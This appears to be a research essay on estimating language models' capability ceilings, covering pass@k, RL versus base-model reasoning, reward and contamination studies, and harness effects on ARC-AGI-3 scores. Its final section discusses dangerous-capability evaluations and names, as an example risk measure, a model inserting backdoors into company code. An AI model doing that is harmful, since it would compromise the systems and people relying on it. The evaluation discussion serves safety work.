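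### Calculating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@10 on a problem is to draw ten answers and see whether any is correct, but the result is then either 0 or 1 and depends heavily on luck. Researchers usually draw a larger number of answers, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate how often a random selection of k answers from those n would include a correct one. Chen and colleagues gave the standard formula in 2021, in work on models that write code:

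pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. If a model is right in 2 of 100 attempts, the share of ten-answer selections with no correct answer is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 80.9%, so pass@10 is 19.1%. Using the observed success rate of 2% directly gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. This shortcut is slightly too low on average, and the formula based on C(n, k) corrects for that.

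A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can distinguish models with the same accuracy. Suppose one model solves each problem on 30% of its attempts, while another always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but at k = 16 the first model scores 99.7% and the second still scores 30%.

### Choosing which answer to submit

Pass@k gives full credit if at least one of k answers is right, as though a perfect checker had picked it out. Someone who needs a single answer has to choose one, and best-of-n does this by scoring n answers and submitting the one with the highest score. Its accuracy equals pass@n if the scoring rule is perfect, and can't exceed pass@n otherwise.

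Taking the most common answer is a simple rule of this kind, but it can miss many problems that the model sometimes solves. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 16 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At least one answer was correct on 36.7% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 16.7%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prefer pass@k because they want to know which problems a model can solve, and a vote or a scoring rule can discard correct answers.

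Best-of-n accuracy can also fall as n grows. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the scoring rule gives each of those 8 out of 10. It gives most wrong answers 3, but one answer in 200 is a wrong one that fools the rule and earns 10. Best-of-4 is then right 92% of the time and best-of-10 is right 95% of the time. Best-of-100 falls to 61% and best-of-1,000 to less than 1%, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that fools the rule. Pass@n keeps rising over the same range. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of more than 250 papers, describes over-optimization against noisy evaluators as a problem that reward designers have to prevent. A low best-of-n score may therefore reflect a weak scoring rule, so it is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

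### Lucky guesses and missed successes

Even a perfect checker of final answers accepts lucky guesses. A program that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so pass@k is almost useless for multiple-choice tests. Lucky guesses are less likely on open-ended questions, but they still happen. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of about 23% and a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

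Yue and colleagues checked whether rare successes were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 questions correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning. AIME 2024 had seven such questions. One was ambiguous, and the model had a valid solution for five of the other six. The model could therefore solve most of these questions by valid reasoning, though the AIME sample is very small. They also tested programming, where guessing hardly ever works because a program has to pass a set of unit tests.

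The opposite error is to conclude from a run of failures that a model can't solve a problem. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, since a model with a rate of 0.3% would fail that many times in a row only 5% of the time. With 256 failures the bound is about 1.2%, and with 64 it is about 4.6%.

Even the bound from 1,000 failures holds only for one prompt and one way of sampling. Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin each answer with the word "Alright", and its pass@16 on 120 AIME problems rose from 30% to 35%. Sampling settings can also rule out some answers. Yue's and Zhang's groups both used a common setting that keeps only the most likely next words, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. A solution that begins with a discarded word will never appear, however large k is. The model may also have solved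 the problem internally without writing the answer, as in the probing experiments on facts.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The effect of a checker's errors on pass@k grows with k. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently each time. A model that can't solve the problem will then appear to have a pass@100 of 99.4%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the false pass@100 is 9.5%, and the false pass@1,024 is 64%. A checker that is adequate for measuring ordinary accuracy may therefore be far too lenient for measuring a ceiling.

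A checker can also reject correct answers. If it rejects half of them at random, a model that succeeds 2% of the time appears to succeed 1% of the time, and its measured pass@10 falls from about 18% to 10%. More samples make up for random errors like these, but they don't help if the checker always rejects a certain form of the answer, such as a fraction where it expects a decimal.

While training a trillion-parameter model on mathematics, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-Zero* that simple matching rules worked for easy problems but became unreliable on harder ones, whose answers could take several valid forms. They replaced the rules with another language model as judge. However, Pan and colleagues cite evidence that such judges favour their own outputs and are influenced by the order of the answers.

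### The claim that RL only makes existing solutions likelier

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RL gives a model new abilities. They studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each attempt right or wrong. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. They also tested models on programming and questions about images.

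The RL models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. One strong RL model started almost 30 points ahead of its base model but ended up behind. In another run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

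The base model had also solved, at least once, nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the RL models solved. On two of these problems, the base model gave the RL model's solutions about as much probability as its own more likely solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL shifts probability towards solutions that the base model already produces, and that RL loses some other solutions.

If they are right, pass@k would be a practical ceiling. RL is one of the strongest methods for improving a model's performance, but an evaluator can't easily tell how much better a longer or better-designed run would do. If the base model's samples already include anything RL can bring out, the evaluator can sample the model a few hundred times and count the problems it solves, without training it. Yue and colleagues use the base model's pass@256 as this upper bound, and find that the pass@1 of six RL algorithms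 is more than 40 points below it.

Distillation did increase the number of problems solved at every k, when a Qwen model was trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues attribute this to reasoning patterns learned from the teacher, which would be consistent with a limit on what the base model knew before. Distillation could also have made the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model produced less than once in several hundred attempts, and their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

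### Rewards that carry no information

Striking support for the claim came from training a model with rewards unrelated to its answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers and by 21.4 points with random rewards.

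Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the model any mathematics, and the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once it has changed a word's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before the rule stops it. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the rule never stops the word from becoming more likely. Random pushes up and down therefore make likely words even more likely. This strengthens the model's existing habits, and one of Qwen's was reasoning in computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65%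 to over 90%, and these models tended to score higher as they used it more.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, which is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the model, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

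That is very strong evidence of leaked test data. To test whether the leak explained the gain, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve what it had memorized.

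Their experiment doesn't quite establish that. The new problems were long calculations with fractions and powers, so they were a different kind of problem from the competition ones as well as being new. Random rewards may have failed there because the model didn't already have a better method for them to strengthen. Newly written competition problems would make a fairer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, but it treats any question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which assumes the point in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math and finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The test problems may still have leaked, however.

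Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format sharply reduced the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, and that much of its improvement during RL only brought it back to the score it got without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that an RL model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt.

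Under any of these explanations, random rewards brought out something the model already had, even if that was mostly memorized answers. The leak also affects how far we can trust comparisons at large k, since a model may need only a few hundred attempts to produce a memorized solution. The leak probably doesn't explain the Minerva result, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, given the first 60% of each Minerva problem, could complete the rest for fewer than 1% of them.

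### Competition mathematics at k = 256 and k = 1,024

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. They drew 512 answers from each model to each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They also tested a mixture in which the base model generates the answer but uses the RL model's next word wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happened at about 4% of positions.

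| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Base with some of the RL model's words | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The first two rows are consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, since the RL model's lead disappears at k = 256. But the base model's score was still rising by about 9 points each time k doubled, so 61.6% is a limit only on what it can do in 256 attempts. Some of the rise at high k may also come from guessing.

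The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, 6.1 points more than the RL model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was 5.9 points, but that could be chance, since the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. Drawing most answers from the RL model and the rest from the base model gave only 61.5%, so the benefit came from combining the two within each answer. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with 68.3% for the base model, 66.8% after RL and 72.5% for the mixture.

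The RL model supplied roughly 250 of the about 6,200 tokens in the mixture's average answer, so the mixture's score shouldn't be read as what the base model already knew. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't show that RL created new lines of reasoning. The results do show that the RL model's own pass@256 understates how useful its choices are, because RL also made its answers less varied. An evaluator who saw the two curves meet could easily miss the good choices RL had added and conclude that it had added nothing.

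Zhang and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the claim, that RL only makes likely answers more likely. If so, sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities should work about as well as RL. On MATH-500, sharpened sampling raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 13 for RL. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, no better than ordinary sampling, while the RL model scored 23.1%. The sharpened samples often ran on without giving an answer, so a better sampler might do more. Starting the base model's answers with "Alright" and letting it write the rest raised pass@1 across the 120 problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL.

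Tang and colleagues saw pass@k rise during RL at a much larger scale. When they trained their trillion-parameter model directly from its base version, pass@1,024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They think that during RL the model first discovers solutions that pretraining had left dormant and then becomes more consistent at producing them.

The early rise counts against the idea that the base model's samples already contain everything RL can reach, but formatting could also explain it. Tang and colleagues rewarded the model for putting its answer in a required format as well as for being correct, and a base model that doesn't use that format may lose credit for problems it can solve. The levelling off is also hard to interpret. By the end of the first stage of training, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, so pass@1,024 could hardly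 rise any further on a test of that difficulty. One curve levelling off in one training run doesn't establish Tang and colleagues' claim that what a model learned in pretraining is a rigid upper bound on RL.

### Tasks that take several steps

Repeated sampling can't make up for a step the model isn't allowed to take. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", a model with a search tool has to find the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, it has to guess the nationality every time. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k, T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of tool use in each.

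Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same 200 questions, one by RL based on whether its final answers were right and the other by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert demonstrations. For each kind of problem, the table shows how many out of 100 each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times, except on the mathematics problems.

| Problems | Original | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
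|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the questions where the second search depends on the first, the RL model scored slightly lower than the original model at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%). It moved ahead at about k = 4 and had its largest lead at k = 64. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL extended what the model could do on these questions and that SFT reduced it.

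The evidence for an extension is thin. RL gained five problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The counts can also move without relevant training. In the mathematics row, the SFT model gained five problems and lost none, though neither copy had trained on any mathematics. Also, 64 failures don't prove that the original model couldn't solve a problem. If its true success rate were 2%, it would fail 64 times in a row about 27% of the time.

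The comparison between RL and SFT is more convincing. On the dependent searches, the RL model solved nine problems that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved only one that the RL model missed. This is probably because SFT made the model repeat itself. In 64 attempts at a problem, the original model tried about 40 different sequences of searches, the RL model 46 and the SFT model 15. An evaluator who fine-tuned this model on good demonstrations before measuring pass@64 would have found a lower ceiling than if they had measured the original model.

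Zhai and colleagues' explanation of how RL helped is closer to Yue's than their conclusion suggests. They think RL made the model more likely to use strategies the original model already used, especially for combining the information it had found. If so, the original model could probably have solved the five extra problems given more than 64 attempts.

### How rare a success RL can build on

If every attempt in a group fails, none has an above-average reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Similarly, RL had nothing to reward in the locked models that wrote random text. This is one reason to expect RL to stay within what the base model can already do, and it suggests that the limit depends on how many attempts the training run makes.

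Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with very small models trained from scratch on nine million simple games. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice. The researchers wrote all the training games, so they could control how often those games showed a player switching in time.

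Nine of ten RL runs with small groups learned the switch when the games showed it in 1 of 23 such decisions, but none of 90 runs did when the games showed it in at most 1 of 232. In those 90 runs, RL reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still earned most of the rewards. The same process could produce a narrowing pass@k curve.

However, with four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The best predictor of whether a run learned it was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. The number of attempts alone was a poor predictor. With about 100,000 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch when they used groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups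 of 256, which leave far fewer groups to learn from.

The figure of 35 comes from this toy world, and larger models may need more or fewer. Suppose a useful method succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each group has 16 attempts. About 1.6% of groups will contain a success, so a run would need about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts, to produce 35 groups with a success on average. A run with a tenth as many attempts would probably fail and might make the method rarer. A researcher who looked only at that run could report that RL can't go beyond the base model, when the run was too short.

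RL also generalized beyond the actions it had rewarded. Runs that learned to switch nearly always did so for all nine rules tested. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore learn a general habit from some problems and use it to solve others on which it had never succeeded, without anyone showing it a solution.

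### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, another approach is to show it some solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit and ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

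The trained models' pass@256, averaged over three mathematics tests, was 9.8 points higher than the original models', while models trained with ordinary RL scored 0.5 points lower. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 times. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases that the originals had solved.

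The 226 is a total for all five models. Each model trained on 60 worked solutions over the three rounds and then solved between 15 and 90 test problems that it had failed before. The worked solutions came from a teacher outside the model, so Cai and colleagues' results can't show that RL alone would have produced the same gains. A comparison run that used the teacher's solutions without RL would help to separate their effects.

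The original models' scores are a bigger concern. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues found that the base version of that model solved 23.3% with one answer per problem. The two groups may have used different versions, prompts or limits on answer length, but 256 attempts shouldn't do worse than one. Something in Cai and colleagues' setup was probably holding the original models back. Part of the 9.8-point gain may come from training that removed this obstacle, so it is unclear how much of the gain was new ability.

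### When a solution counts as new

Zhai and colleagues count a problem as an extended capability only if the trained model can solve it and the original can't with any number of attempts. Taken literally, almost nothing would qualify, since even Harding and Sharadin's model that picks words at random would eventually write a correct solution. Evaluators therefore have to compare the original model's success rate with what guessing would achieve, and check that the reasoning behind its successes is valid.

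Suppose a model fails a problem 256 times but solves it after RL. If the original model solves the problem once in 2,000 attempts, with sound reasoning, then RL uncovered the solution. The same is true if the original model solves it with a different prompt, provided the prompt doesn't contain the method. A solution is more plausibly new if the original model does no better than chance over many thousands of attempts and several prompts, and the trained model succeeds only after training on solutions from another source. The distilled Qwen model may be an example, though Yue and colleagues didn't sample its base model enough times to be sure.

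Long tasks are harder to classify. Suppose a task has five steps and the original model makes the right choice at each one 10% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 100,000 attempts, so even its pass@1,024 is only about 1%. If RL raises the rate at each step to 60%, the model will complete the task 8% of the time. Each step was already well within the model's ability and the rewards only reinforced the right choices, so RL can reasonably be said to have uncovered the steps. Whether the model already had the skill to complete the whole task depends on whether the definition of latent knowledge allows training. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, which allows only prompts, the model lacked that skill unless some prompt would have made all five choices reliable.

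Researchers who report newly solvable problems could learn a lot by sampling the original model many more times on those problems alone. For each of the five dependent-search questions that Zhai and colleagues' RL model gained, 3,000 attempts would have at least a 95% chance of producing a correct answer if the original model's success rate were above 0.1%. The total of 15,000 attempts is about a sixth of the number they drew from each model in their main experiment.

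## Gains found in released models without retraining

People often find better ways to run a model after its release. If a new setup gets a much higher score with the same weights, the old score was below the model's upper limit. In an early example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose from 5% to 71%. The models in these cases have no planted skill and get no further training, so the results avoid two of the main doubts about the laboratory experiments.

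The setup may still supply part of the skill. It determines what the model retains from one step to the next, which tools and instructions it has, how long it can work and how often it can retry. Memory mostly returns the model's own earlier conclusions. A tool may do work that the model can't, such as searching through thousands of possible moves. Retries give the model more chances to succeed by luck.

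### Expressing the gains as training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains on a common scale. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. Suppose models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute score 40%, 50% and 60%. If a search tool raises the smallest model's score from 40% to 47%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10^0.7, or about five times the training compute.

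"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) uses published results to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gains from tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods of choosing among answers, and generated training data. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Some of them include fine-tuning, typically at less than 1% of the cost of the original training, so the estimates don't describe unchanged weights alone. The estimates also depend on how scores rise with compute on each benchmark, so a technique worth a twentyfold increase on one test may be worth very little on another.

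### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, provides a more recent and more direct comparison. At each step, the model receives a grid of colours and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model uses on each level with a human baseline. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, so a lower score can reflect wasted moves as well as unsolved levels.

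In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had published a fuller comparison for an earlier model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve each game, but it has to decide which notes to carry forward. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort:

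| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At the same level of effort, the adapter added between 36 and 81 points. It also cut the cost by 34–60%, so more computing doesn't explain the gain. In runs where both setups solved the game, the adapter was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

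The scores from the standard setup alone would have been very misleading. From medium effort upwards they rise by 16 points, then 4.5, then 3.4, and an evaluator who extended that curve would probably have put the model's limit in the 60s. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this kind of levelling off as typical when models reason for longer. Here it reflected the limit of what extra reasoning could achieve with the standard setup, since the same model scored over 96% with the other setup at every level of effort.

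With the adapter, more effort brought almost no gain, and none above "high". This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because there was hardly any room left to improve. The test also gives no extra credit for beating the human baseline, and at maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. The model's ability may therefore go well beyond what a score of 100% can show.

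### What the standard setup discarded

OpenAI investigated the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup in July because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of what it had tried.

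OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI says it uses these settings in its own products. It has an interest in showing that official scores understate its models' abilities, but ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra found an even larger difference in points.

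In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had earlier examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out why the two models scored below 1%. That work prompted OpenAI to read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and OpenAI attributed much of the model's confusion to the setup. Reading a failed attempt can show that a model lost track of a game, but only a second run under different conditions can show whether it could have kept track.

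OpenAI made the two changes one after the other. Once GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past reasoning, it spent less time thinking before each action and was much better at learning as it played. Compaction then raised its score and reduced the amount it wrote. But the 38.3% score includes both changes, and ARC Prize's adapter also combines them, so neither figure shows how many points each change added. ARC Prize's results at the lowest setting may indicate which change matters more for GPT-6 Astra. The adapter added 61.5 points there, and if "none" really leaves the model with little private reasoning to preserve, most of that gain would have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. A related cause might explain why low effort did worse than none on the standard setup. A model that doesn't reason privately may do more of its thinking in notes that the setup keeps. Running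 the model with only one change at a time would test both ideas.

### How much of the gap was the model's own knowledge

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for relying on the 99.9% score (a harness is the software around a model). The headline overstates the harness's part, because retained reasoning and compaction aren't enough for a model that can't work out the games. GPT-5.6 Sol also had both in OpenAI's test, and it reached only 38.3%. The two tests used different games, but the public games don't seem to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score was higher on them than on the unpublished ones.

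ARC Prize says the adapter gives the model no facts about the games, no code and no strategy advice. It preserves only material from the model's own work and the games it has played. The adapter score is therefore better for estimating what the weights contain, though ARC Prize can't read the preserved reasoning and has to rely on OpenAI's account of it.

The standard score also measures skill at choosing what to write down. GPT-6 Astra's notes were precise and used its own shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but they evidently left out things it needed later. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained, so they may have had little reason to learn to take complete notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed with the standard setup. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize also defended the setup after OpenAI's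 July post, arguing that leaving out company-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

Models also differ in how much they lose under the standard setup. Faisal reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard setup and 97.5% with an adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Fable 5.2's score as 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, which is slightly behind Astra's 100%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are tested with their own memory systems.

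The same list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, without naming the setups. With the standard setup for both models, which were released less than two months apart, the gain was about 55 points rather than the 92 points the list suggests.

### Setups that add tools or a method

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The model already had the knowledge to write these programs, but running them let a computer do searches that the model might not have managed by itself. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

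In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a larger gain from Schema, a setup in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen so far, and uses it to plan. With unchanged weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games using Schema, compared with an official score of 13.3% and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Using OpenAI's figure as the model's upper limit would therefore have underestimated its performance with Schema by 57 points.

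It is harder to say how much of the 95.35% came from what the model already knew. The model wrote the programs, but the researchers designed the procedure. If the model would never have thought of working this way, it arguably got part of the skill from them. The researchers could also have studied the public games while designing the procedure.

Schema's scoring rule also helped. Schema ran GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort first, reran any game that scored below 80 at maximum effort, and kept the higher score. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 90 each time it plays a game. Its average is 75, but rerunning every score of 60 once and keeping the better result raises the average to 82.5 without any change in ability. An effect of that size could easily change which of two good setups scores higher, but it can't explain a rise from 13% to 95%. The result of about 99% in the title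 is even less suitable as a measure of one model, because it combines runs of Claude Opus 4.8 with reruns by Claude Fable 5.

### Which cases become known

People mostly hear about new setups that worked. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, announced that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its toolkit, compared with an official 30.16%. A team whose toolkit made no difference would have little to announce. OpenAI started looking for problems because GPT-5.6 Sol's score seemed too low, and a company has less reason to investigate a score that looks about right.

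Failures are occasionally reported. ARC Prize noted that one winning team in an ARC-AGI-3 competition milestone had its best run with all the extra machinery it had built switched off. The team also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard, which is a reason for caution about Schema's scores.

This kind of selection can create apparent gains where there are none, but only fairly small ones. Suppose 50 teams each try a setup that has no real effect, and chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the 50 will appear to have gained almost 7 points. Gaps of 30 points or more on the same model need another explanation. One genuine success is enough to show that an earlier score was too low, however many failures go unreported. But unreported failures make it impossible to work out from the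 published cases how large the gap usually is.

Scores are also hard to compare over time because even a standard setup can change. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, ARC Prize rewrote its default instructions to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to the thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 exceeded the spending limit for a test, which was then $10,000. The standard runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $26,000 and $50,000. Part of the difference between an old standard score and a new one may therefore come from better instructions or a larger budget.

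Outsiders also can't check that a closed model's weights stayed the same between tests. A company can update a model without changing its name, and a later test may then give a higher score for reasons unrelated to the setup. This is a greater concern with Strands' comparison than with ARC Prize's. Strands compared its own run of Opus 5 with an earlier official score, while ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both setups itself and published both sets of scores on the day the model came out.

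Evaluators would get a better record by choosing several setups in advance, running every new model with all of them and publishing the results whether or not the score rose. ARC Prize has decided to do part of this by reporting both standard and adapter scores from now on. Two setups are enough to reveal a gap as large as GPT-6 Astra's, but they would have missed most of the gain Schema got from GPT-5.6 Sol.

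## What a low estimate does to safety claims

Low scores on a puzzle benchmark do little harm, but developers use similar tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. According to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the company had until then considered its models safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. This is an inability argument, which depends on an estimate of the most a model can do.

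### The step that needs an upper bound

Suppose experts agree that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A developer tests a new model, gets a score of 40%, and argues as follows:

1. A model that can't complete 50% of these tasks can't cause severe harm.
2. This model can't complete 50% of them.
3. So the model is safe to release.

The test shows only that the model can complete about 40% of the tasks. To get to step 2, the developer has to assume that no method an attacker might use would add ten points. If someone later finds scaffolding that adds 15 points, the same weights score 55%, which means step 2 was already false on the day of release, even if the developer ran the test without mistakes.

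Chance alone can use up most of the ten points. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 40% runs from about 30% to 50%. That interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks but not for the higher score that better elicitation might produce, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Underestimation also favours whoever reports the result. Underestimating the ceiling makes a training method look better by inflating its PGR, and underestimating dangerous skill makes a model look safer. A developer who puts less effort into elicitation will therefore tend to get a more reassuring score.

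Developers usually guard against a low estimate with a safety margin. With a margin of 15 points, the developer would treat any model scoring 35% or more as dangerous, and this one would need safeguards before release. But the size of the margin is hard to justify. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows by 66 points. A 66-point margin would exceed the 50% threshold, so even a model that scored zero would count as dangerous. A margin can be useful only if the developer has tried the obvious improvements and has some evidence that any remaining gains are small.

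### From a test score to a risk

Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or contains easier parts of it. It elicits the best performance it can on the proxy, then extrapolates from that result to the original risk.

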